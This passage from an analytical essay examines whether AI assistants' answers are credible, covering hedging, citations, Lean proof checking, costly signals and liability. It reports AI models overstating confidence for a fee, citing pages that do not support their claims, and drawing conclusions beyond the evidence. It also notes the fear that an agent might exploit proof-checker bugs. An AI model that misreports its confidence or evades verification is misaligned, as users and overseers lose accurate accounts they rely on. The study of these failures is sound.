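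That ranking seems to contradict the claim that numbers reveal more than prose. But Terranova and colleagues told their models to express confidence in both formats, whereas the models in Sadi and colleagues' study hedged without being asked. The request may therefore matter as much as the format. An advantage of numbers is that a model has to give one for every answer, whereas an answer without a hedge could reflect either confidence or unstated doubt.

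Numbers are also more precise for the reader than hedges. In Terranova and colleagues' study, people read sentences containing hedges and gave the range of confidence that each seemed to express. For English, the ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide, so even a model that chose its hedges perfectly would convey only a rough interval.

Language models are also often bad at putting uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a hundred predicted probabilities of an event, such as a flood. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. On a scale where 1 means the phrases always follow the order of the underlying numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for certainty. The models kept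 choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Stating the relevant figures in the prompt did not help, so the difficulty was in turning numbers into words. GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread of the predictions in another way, so the size of the deficit depends on how certainty is defined.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the same input with different instructions on how to express a judgment. Some instructions made the final answers less reliable, but the team could still read a reliable judgment from the models' internal activity after removing the part that varied with the instructions. At least some bad answers therefore come from models failing to express what they know.

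Together, these results largely resolve the conflict. Models convey a lot when the prompt requires them to report one specific quantity, such as the number in the Crawford–Sobel game, the yes-or-no judgment on a research question, or a larger model's confidence in a trivia answer. When they answer in open prose, they also have to choose what to mention and how strongly to state it, and much of the information is lost or obscured. This can happen even with a direct question. Of the five phrasings Zyskind tried, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet, because the models were still free to answer in prose.

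### Strategy or habit

If these answers were strategic, their wording should change with what the sender stands to gain. It did in the Confidence Game experiment, where a model given a strategic role and a fee overstated its chances on tasks it knew it would probably fail, even when asked for a number. But in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, instructions to pursue a payoff made almost no difference, and the models revealed more than strategic senders would. Their behaviour looks more like a habit of reporting the requested number, adjusted by any other number in the prompt.

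The strong influence of the closest paper suggests that the asymmetry in Zyskind's experiment comes from a habit of treating resemblance as overlap. A strategic explanation fits the results less well. Training that penalised visible mistakes would encourage models to hedge only about open questions, because a single overlooked paper refutes the claim that nobody has studied a question, whereas the claim that someone has studied it comes with a paper to cite. But such hedges should become rare as the model becomes surer, and they did not. In 127 of the 210 cases where a model put the chance of an earlier study of a constructed question at 10 per cent or less, its ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

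Incentives explain only half of what Sadi and colleagues found. They cite an argument by Kalai and others that tests that score only accuracy reward guessing, because admitting ignorance gets no points. This would explain why the models answered most of the incomplete questions, but not why hedges were missing, since such tests score a hedged right answer the same as a plain one.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) shows that the hedges could be missing without any strategic cause. It examined small, older models that had never been trained on human ratings. Invented history was two and a half to four times as surprising to GPT-2 XL as real history, by a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. Yet the model used no more words of doubt when it answered unfamiliar questions. The study concludes that the use of such words followed the conventions of the training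 text, but its test of English models used only 30 questions.

Another sign of habit is that a small intervention can change a model's wording. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, starting a model's response with "Wait a minute" made it object to false statements more often, without changing anybody's payoff. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true.

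Habit and strategy can overlap, because training may have rewarded the habit. These experiments cannot rule that out, since none of them varied the rewards during training. The distinction still matters for the babbling argument, in which answers stay uninformative because users are inattentive. A habit can persist even when every user reads closely, and a user can sometimes get round it by asking a different form of question, even if no other user changes her behaviour.

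## Whether checkable claims make answers informative

Asking an assistant for a number can reveal more of what it knows, but the user still has to trust the number, because a mistaken assistant can write "95 per cent" as easily as a correct one. The proof that babbling is always possible does not apply to hard evidence, because a mistaken assistant cannot produce it.

### Why silence can be bad news

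The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose an assistant's answers about timing belts are right with probability 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, depending on how much it knows about the car, and the driver considers the three equally likely. The assistant knows its own reliability and always wants to seem as reliable as possible. It can show evidence of its reliability or stay silent, but it cannot fake evidence.

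1. If assistants never showed evidence, the driver would put their reliability at the average, 0.7. An assistant with a reliability of 0.9 therefore gains by showing its evidence.
2. Silence then comes only from assistants at 0.7 or 0.5, so she values it at 0.6. The assistant at 0.7 now gains by showing its evidence too.
3. Silence then comes only from the assistant at 0.5, and she values it at 0.5. That assistant does equally well whether it shows its evidence or not.

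Economists call this unravelling. Every sender except the worst discloses, and the driver learns the truth in every case. She would have learned nothing from cheap talk, because the assistant wants to seem reliable whatever the truth is. With the payoffs of the belt example, she needs to be two-thirds sure before acting. Without evidence, she acts on every answer and gains 0.1 on average. After unravelling, she ignores the assistant that is right half the time, and her average gain rises to 0.27.

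The argument depends on her knowing that the assistant has evidence to show. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose the assistant has evidence only half the time, whatever its reliability, and cannot prove that it has none. If the assistant at 0.5 hides its evidence and the others show theirs, silence comes from two sources. Half of all assistants have nothing to show, and their average reliability is 0.7. Another sixth have evidence of a reliability of 0.5 and withhold it. The value of silence is therefore

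(1/2 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.5) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.65

The assistant at 0.7 still prefers to show its evidence, but the one at 0.5 does better by staying silent, so unravelling stops there. The driver ignores silent answers because their 0.65 chance of being right is just below her threshold, so she misses some from assistants that are right nine times in ten but have no evidence. Her average gain is 0.13, half of what full unravelling gave her. Silence becomes more suspicious as evidence becomes more common. If assistants had evidence 90 per cent of the time, a silent answer would have only a 0.55 chance of being right.

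People may also fail to infer bad news from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, the sender saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed higher, and the receiver earned more by guessing accurately. Senders revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence and guessed too high.

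If the driver makes this mistake and values silence at 0.7, she acts on every answer, including those from the assistant that is right half the time. She then gains 0.1 on average, the same as if no assistant had any evidence.

### Quotations and links

The most familiar evidence in an assistant's answer is a link to a source, sometimes with a quotation. The user can open the page in seconds, but to check the evidence she also has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. She should also consider whether the assistant left out evidence against the claim, which may take an expert to find.

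In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI assistants invented only 1 to 2 per cent of the links they cited. The researchers analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to the same companies' models.

The bigger problem is that a real page often doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with citations. An AI judge then compared the claims with the cited pages. These are the results for some of the models:

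| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who only glances at where the links lead would therefore think these reports are much better than they are. Letting the models do more research made the problem worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

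The test was strict, though. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and it failed any claim the judge was uncertain about. Other tests give different figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), one benchmark put citation accuracy between 78 and 94 per cent, while the best system in another scored 65 per cent for citation quality. All these results come from models that companies have since replaced.

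Whether a cited page supports a claim is a useful signal if somebody checks. In the analysis by Amani and colleagues, claims in ChatGPT's answers scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when no cited page or search result did. The presence of citations alone is less useful. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no significant relationship between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were. GPT-5, for example, ranked second for citing and fifth for accuracy. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship, but any relationship would probably be weak if both good and bad assistants attach links to nearly everything.

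A missing link is also hard to interpret. Of the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so answers without sources are much more common from GPT-5.3-chat. All four models scored higher for factual accuracy on the questions they answered without searching (3.97 against 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat and 4.36 against 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6), presumably because they searched when a question was harder. In Dye's model, by contrast, having evidence is unrelated to reliability. A user who applied the disclosure argument to these assistants would distrust the answers that are more accurate on average.

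### When every citation is accurate

An assistant can mislead a user even when the cited passage supports its claim, because the assistant chose the passage. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined this problem in reports by seven systems. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another for qualifications and contrary evidence. A judge model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

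In one case, a report concluded that a way of generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than methods based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of the cited papers found that people preferred its token model's images to a Stable Diffusion model's, but a table in the same paper showed that the token model did worse on a standard benchmark.

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a rating of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions met that threshold, compared with 45 to 54 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85 to 93 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's. These shares may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's warnings in a sample. They may also be too low, because the method looked for contrary evidence only in documents that the reports cited, so it would miss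 a document that the assistant had found and left out. A user would miss it too, and she can count an omission against the assistant only if she knows what it could have shown her.

Part of the problem is that the assistants opened few of the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, and both relied on excerpts from search results for the rest. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions reduced the share much less.

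### How often users open the sources

Users rarely open the sources cited in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1 per cent of visits. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60 per cent of adults said they read these summaries at least sometimes. Many searches need no checking, though, and someone who wants to know a film's running time has little reason to click.

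Even people with a reason to check an assistant's references do so only occasionally. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references attracted the most interest, and the students clicked on about 12 per cent of them. The sample is tiny, but the task should have encouraged more checking than ordinary use does.

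If hardly anyone opens the links, an assistant loses little by citing a weak source. Users who check mainly surprising answers also give a company a reason to tell them what they expect.

### Code and tests

A user can check code without reading it by running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This takes seconds, and anyone can repeat it. Tests that the user can run herself are evidence, unlike an assistant's statement that all tests passed, which is still cheap talk.

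Passing a test shows only that the program works for the input it tries. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a hundred randomly chosen tests will all pass about 90 per cent of the time. The assistant may also have written the tests, and then a misunderstanding can affect both the tests and the program. If a shopkeeper wants prices rounded up and the assistant thinks she wants them rounded down, the program will be wrong and will pass every test. She could still catch the mistake by reading the tests, because a line stating that 2.01 should become 2 is much easier to understand than the program.

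Formal verification goes further by proving that a program has some property for every possible input. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money. A programmer writes a logical formula stating that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to every customer who dislikes risk. A solver either proves the formula or produces an example of a customer for whom it fails. The proof covers customers no tester thought of, but it does not show that the investments will make money.

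### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers the clearest case of an answer that nobody has to take on an assistant's word. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's assistant, Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper set out the argument. Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof only as 17 million lines of source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

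*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already accepted, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Even an assistant that wanted to deceive people could not get a false theorem past a sound kernel, so a babbling equilibrium cannot survive when answers are checked this way.

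The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
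3. The code proves that statement and not merely a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it with the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The checks took far less time than a human reading would have. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules had compiled and passed through Lean's kernel by the evening of the release. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

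Several checkers were necessary because any one of them may have a flaw. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered some in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted. In response, he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

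Software can compile the code, compare the statements and check the steps, but people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. The kernel checks only that the statement follows from the axioms. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula that looks familiar to a newcomer may not express the intended claim. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had to examine only a short statement and the definitions behind it, and they had done so before the proof existed.

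Other results have had less scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal only after further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on these papers. A passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One such paper concerns Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily believe that a computer had checked more than it had. A working link can mislead in a similar way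 when the page does not support the claim.

### A guarantee that users cannot check

Most people cannot run a proof checker or read a formal statement, so for them the news that something has a proof is once again a claim that they must take on trust. Tausch and colleagues tested how people respond to such a claim. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an adviser. Participants read about one of four advisers:

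| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about quality checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by an inspection agency | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three AI advisers. The higher median for the verified one is suggestive at most. Verification did make people feel they understood the adviser better, with an average of 3.30 out of 5 compared with 2.95 for the AI without quality checks. Learning how the investment had turned out after five years affected trust much more than any of the guarantees did.

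The money was imaginary, and participants never saw a proof, only a short description on a simulated bank website. The bank could have written that description even if it were false, so participants could reasonably have given it little weight. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to proof, but it suggests that a company can't expect a proof to persuade users who can't check it and have no trusted expert to check it for them.

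### Which everyday answers have checkable parts

Few everyday questions have an answer that a computer can prove or test, but many have a part that the user can check in a document. The advice to replace the belt rests on the claims that the car has a timing belt rather than a chain, that the manufacturer recommends a new belt after a certain age or mileage, and that the car has reached it. The driver can confirm these from the service schedule and the odometer. Whether her own belt would have lasted another two years remains a judgement. Similarly, a patient can find the usual dose of a medicine in its leaflet, but not whether he needs the medicine.

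The disclosure argument works best for questions like these, because the user knows that the document exists. Manufacturers publish service schedules, so the driver has some reason to be suspicious if the assistant gives an interval without quoting a schedule. No such document exists for someone who asks whether to change jobs, so a lack of evidence in that answer means little. After the work, the driver could also ask the garage for the old belt. This would confirm that she got a new one, which is the kind of verifiability that experiments on expert markets study, but it wouldn't confirm that she needed it.

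Breaking an answer into small claims does not by itself make checking worthwhile. When the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, as in the tipping-point example, a full check is worth 0.1 to the driver, so she won't do it if the effort is 0.12. If the assistant divides the answer into four claims that each take 0.03 of effort to check, and an error is equally likely in any of them, each check is worth only 0.025, so she still won't check.

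Splitting the answer into claims divides the benefit of checking as well as the effort. Checking is more worthwhile if the user can tell which claim is most likely to be wrong. If three-quarters of the errors concern the service interval, checking that claim alone is worth 0.075. A format that reduces the total effort also helps, such as one that shows the relevant line of the schedule next to the claim instead of a link to a 300-page manual.

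Even when every small claim is true, the conclusion may not follow. Singha Roy and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. One report cited evidence that each of three techniques can make an AI model faster, then concluded that a very large model using all three would stay fast. None of the evidence covered the combination, but a user who checked the three claims separately would have found nothing wrong.

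Some evidence suggests that easier checks change behaviour. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong moves when a precise description let them compare the chosen piece with the request, and fewer still when they could see the AI's board. Neither check required clicking or searching. People seem to want similarly easy checks from chatbots. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants preferred excerpts tied to particular claims over bare links, and one said she would probably skip a link if she was in a rush. But these were the stated preferences of only eight people.

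No field experiment has yet shown that splitting answers into claims leads ordinary users to check more of them. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) illustrates how much the effort of checking could matter. Its simulated users, who tired of checking and recovered between sessions, verified 34.5 per cent of the results they saw, compared with 70.2 per cent when checking never tired them. Zerhoudi assumed the effort levels, so these figures are not estimates of real behaviour.

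Another option is to have software do the reading. Singha Roy and colleagues asked two models to revise their reports using evidence that the researchers' agents had extracted from the cited documents. The evidence was between a tenth and a fifth as long as the documents, but it improved the reports at least as much as the full text did. An independent checker of this kind could attach the most important qualification to each claim, so the user would not have to look for it. She would then have to trust the checker, and if she saw only a tick beside each claim, she would be in much the same position as the investors who read that their adviser was formally verified.

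## Whether costly signals and liability make answers credible

A user who cannot check an answer, or have someone else check it, might still believe it if the assistant would lose too much by giving a false one. The loss can come with the message, as when writing takes effort, or later, as a refund or damages.

### Why the cost has to differ

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described a job market in which workers use education to show employers that they are able. To be credible, such a signal must cost a true claimant less than being believed is worth, and a false claimant more. A degree can meet this condition if less able people find studying harder, even if nobody learns anything useful.

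A costly signal makes an answer credible only if it costs more to send with wrong advice than with right advice, which is Spence's condition. Suppose being believed is worth 1. Everyone will send a signal that costs everyone 0.5, and nobody will send one that costs everyone 1.5, so neither helps users tell right advice from wrong. Length, polish and detail fail Spence's condition in an assistant's answers because they cost almost nothing to produce whether the advice is right or wrong. If users rewarded long answers, assistants would write long answers in both cases.

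### What AI writing tools did to job applications

Careful writing was better evidence when a person had to produce it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. The applications date from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The website added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. A language model scored how closely each proposal addressed the job, on a scale from 0 to 18, and click records showed how long each worker had spent on the proposal.

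| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to do the job well. Employers could therefore learn something about a worker from how tailored the proposal was. In the later period, proposals from the website's tool averaged 11.9 for tailoring, and those that took more time scored lower. The remaining link between tailoring and good results was small enough to be due to chance.

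The later proposals' scores varied more than the earlier ones, but the variation no longer helped employers predict who would do good work. Similarly, an assistant's answers can differ in length and tone in ways that don't help users tell which answers are right.

A comparison over three years could reflect other changes, such as the doubling of applications per job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to a natural experiment. It uses 5.8 million applications to the same website from January to September 2023. The website launched its writing tool without warning and offered it only to workers on certain paid plans, and employers could not see who had used it. Access to the tool increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most.

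After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (employers contacting applicants) fell by 52 per cent. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it. Employers turned to work history instead, and the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent. The estimate of the fall for tailoring compares the whole market before and after the launch, and GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain all of the fall.

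Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market of 2021 and 2022 with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win the jobs back by charging less. Nobody has observed these shifts. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the first months, though they did not measure ability directly.

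### When cheap writing helps the reader

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI tools can make writing more or less informative, depending on whom they help more. Readers find it harder to tell experts from non-experts when a tool mainly improves the non-experts' pitches, and easier when it helps experts much more.

An online experiment in 2023 tested this with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. The writers produced job applications or business pitches, half of them in a field they knew and half in one they didn't. They wrote each pitch alone and then revised it with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience in the field knew whether a pitch had been revised with ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that its writer was an expert.

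Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher but correctly discounted the improvement on average, and did not think that more of the writers were experts. They were, however, less able to tell which writers were experts. Cowgill and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 4 to 9 per cent. The 4 per cent figure, which measures the evaluators' uncertainty, is fairly secure. The 9 per cent figure depends on analysing errors on a logarithmic scale; the average squared error rose by only about 1 per cent, which could be chance. Evaluators also said they would pay 6 to 9 per cent more for further evidence, such as a background check, although no money changed hands.

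Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, perhaps because experts knew their field's English vocabulary and could direct the tool better. Evaluators' errors in judging these writers fell by roughly 16 per cent on the logarithmic scale, though a second measure showed no clear improvement.

These studies concern people who use AI tools to impress employers. Unlike most users of an assistant, employers hire repeatedly and see how the work turns out, so they can learn that a polished proposal no longer means much. A driver who never learns whether her belt needed replacing could go on treating a polished answer as a sign of care.

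### How small a difference can matter

The hiring results also suggest that a credible signal need not take much effort. Before ChatGPT, the average worker spent less than 90 seconds on an application, yet employers valued a well-tailored one as much as a substantial discount.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* provides a theoretical counterpart, modeling groups that may be peaceful or hostile. Cheap talk reveals nothing in this model, but the message conveys some information if sending it reduces one type of sender's payoff even slightly more than the other's. That information may still be worth nothing to the receiver. In the earlier example, the driver gains nothing on average unless the penalty for a false mark exceeds what the assistant gains by deceiving her.

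Large lies are easier to prevent if their cost grows with their size. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses two senders who both know the truth, want opposite decisions and face higher costs the further they depart from the truth. The game has no babbling equilibrium, although every equilibrium involves some misreporting. When the truth is far from the point at which the receiver would change her decision, both senders report it, because a lie big enough to change her mind would cost the sender more than it would gain them. An assistant with such costs might exaggerate the wear on a partly worn belt, but it would not call a new one worn out.

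### A bond on confident answers

A contract or a court can create costs of this kind, though an assistant's words alone cannot. Suppose the assistant's company gains 1 whenever the driver accepts a committed answer, and must pay a penalty *F* if someone later judges that answer wrong. A wrong answer draws the penalty with probability 0.1, and a right answer draws it by mistake with probability 0.02.

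The expected penalty is 0.1*F* for a wrong answer and 0.02*F* for a right one. If *F* is 12, the expected penalties are 1.2 and 0.24. The company would lose 0.2 on average by committing to a wrong answer and gain 0.76 by committing to a right one, so it commits only when the assistant is right. Without the bond, no message could help the driver, but with it she can act on every committed answer and gain 0.6 per question, the same as under truthful reporting.

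Any *F* between 10 and 50 separates right answers from wrong ones in this way. Below 10, the company still gains by committing to a wrong answer, and above 50 it has no reason to commit even when it is right. Babbling remains an equilibrium, because the company gains nothing by committing if the driver ignores every answer. But if the company unexpectedly committed to an answer, she would have reason to believe it, because the company would gain from being believed only if the answer was right.

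If wrong answers are never detected, no bond works, however large, because the company would pay only when someone misjudged a right answer. A bond also fails if the company pays the penalty no more often for wrong answers than for right ones, since any *F* large enough to make false confidence unprofitable would also make true confidence unprofitable.

Detection can be rare, though, as long as mistaken penalties are much rarer. Suppose mechanics inspected the old belts from one job in a hundred and recognised every unnecessary replacement among them. The penalty would then have to exceed 100. If they wrongly condemned one in every hundred good recommendations they inspected, a right answer would be penalised only once in 10,000 cases. Any penalty between 100 and 10,000 would then work, if the company could afford it.

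### Refunds, warranties and courts

A refund is usually too small a penalty to make an answer credible, because it returns only the price, which is about what the company gained. If one wrong answer in ten is discovered, the company still keeps nine-tenths of what it earns from false confidence. Discovery also requires someone who can check the answer. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a report written partly with AI for the Australian government, after a university researcher noticed that it cited works that did not exist.

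A warranty can cover more than the purchase price. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, has promised to cover any penalty and interest that result from a calculation error. Tax authorities check the calculations, so a customer can learn of an error without finding it herself. But the promise covers only arithmetic, and a customer who gets poor financial advice may never be told that it was poor.

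A company paid by result earns nothing unless the work succeeds, but this helps only if someone can recognise success. As Galdin and Silbert describe, employers on Freelancer.com pay for fixed-price jobs on completion, often in stages, and can dispute unsatisfactory work. This works for a website or program, which the employer can try out. Intercom has charged businesses 99 cents for each customer query that its assistant, Fin, resolves, and has counted a query as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Customers who believe a wrong answer also leave, so when they cannot judge the answer, the fee rewards whatever they accept, whether or not it is right.

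Courts can impose penalties well above the price of an answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. Its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger discovered the error because the airline refused his claim, but a user given bad advice about a belt would get no such refusal to reveal the error.

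The effect of liability also depends on who is penalized. Cowgill and colleagues mention an American lawyer who used ChatGPT to improve a court filing. The judge found invented quotations in it and punished the lawyer. Such penalties give lawyers a strong reason to check what an assistant writes, but they give the company that provides the assistant no direct reason to make its answers more reliable.

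### When the penalty is too harsh

A common objection to liability is that it would make assistants hide behind caveats. The bond example shows when this would happen. So far the assistant has known whether its answer was right. Suppose instead that it only knows the probability *p* that the answer is right. The expected penalty for committing is then *F*(0.1 − 0.08*p*), and the company commits if this is less than 1:

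| Penalty *F* | The company commits if the chance that the answer is right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 12 | 21% |
| 21.4 | 67% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 50 or more | never commits |

The driver should act on an answer if it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. A penalty of 12 was enough when the assistant knew the truth, but at that level an uncertain assistant would commit to many answers she should ignore. A penalty of 21.4 makes the company's threshold for committing to an answer match her threshold for acting on it. At 40, the company hedges on answers that are 80 or 90 per cent likely to be right, which she would gladly act on. Above 50, it adds a caveat to every answer, which is the boilerplate that liability was meant to prevent.

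No single penalty suits every question. If a wrong answer would lose the user 19 instead of 2, she needs to be 95 per cent sure, and the matching penalty is about 42. A court that bases damages on the harm done would adjust the penalty in the right direction, but it would have to account for errors that nobody detects.

How the law treats caveats matters as much as the size of the penalty. If any caveat protects the company from liability, it will add one to every answer. If no caveat does, it is liable for wrong answers with or without one, so it has no reason to add caveats to doubtful answers. A workable rule would have to let caveats protect the company only if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. A court applying that rule would need to look at many of the assistant's answers, not just one disputed conversation.

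There is little evidence on whether liability has had this effect on assistants. Sharma and colleagues found that medical disclaimers almost disappeared between 2022 and 2025. This suggests that fear of lawsuits was not driving companies to add them, but it cannot show what harsher rules would do.

### Markets for expert advice

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested a liability rule with AI experts in experimental markets for credence goods. Each market had four experts and four consumers, who met only once. Each consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and did not know which, but the expert always diagnosed it correctly. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the consumer. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Experts posted a price for each treatment, from 1 to 11.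 A consumer who chose an expert had to accept the treatment and pay, and one who stayed out received 1.6.

Erlei compared three sets of rules:

- With no institution, experts could give either treatment and charge either price.
- Under verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they had received, so experts had to charge the price for that treatment.
- Under liability, experts had to solve the problem, but could still charge the higher price for the cheap treatment.

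In theory, without verifiability or liability, self-interested experts always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Competition pushes that price down to 3, and consumers earn 2 on average because half of them still have their problem. Under verifiability, an expert can make honesty believable by charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Each treatment then earns a profit of 1, so the expert has no reason to give the wrong one, and consumers earn 5. Under liability, experts charge everyone 5 and must solve every problem, so consumers also earn 5.

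When the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all the roles, no consumer chose an expert under the first two rules, but every consumer did under liability. Erlei then recruited people as consumers. The table shows results for AI experts that were instructed to maximise their own payoff and had no data from earlier markets.

| Rules | Experts | Share of possible income achieved | Combined income of four consumers |
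|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | Human | 61% | 7.4 |
| No institution | AI | 37% | 3.6 |
| Verifiability | Human | 65% | 8.6 |
| Verifiability | AI | 39% | 5.2 |
| Liability | Human | 84% | 10.1 |
| Liability | AI | 84% | 7.6 |

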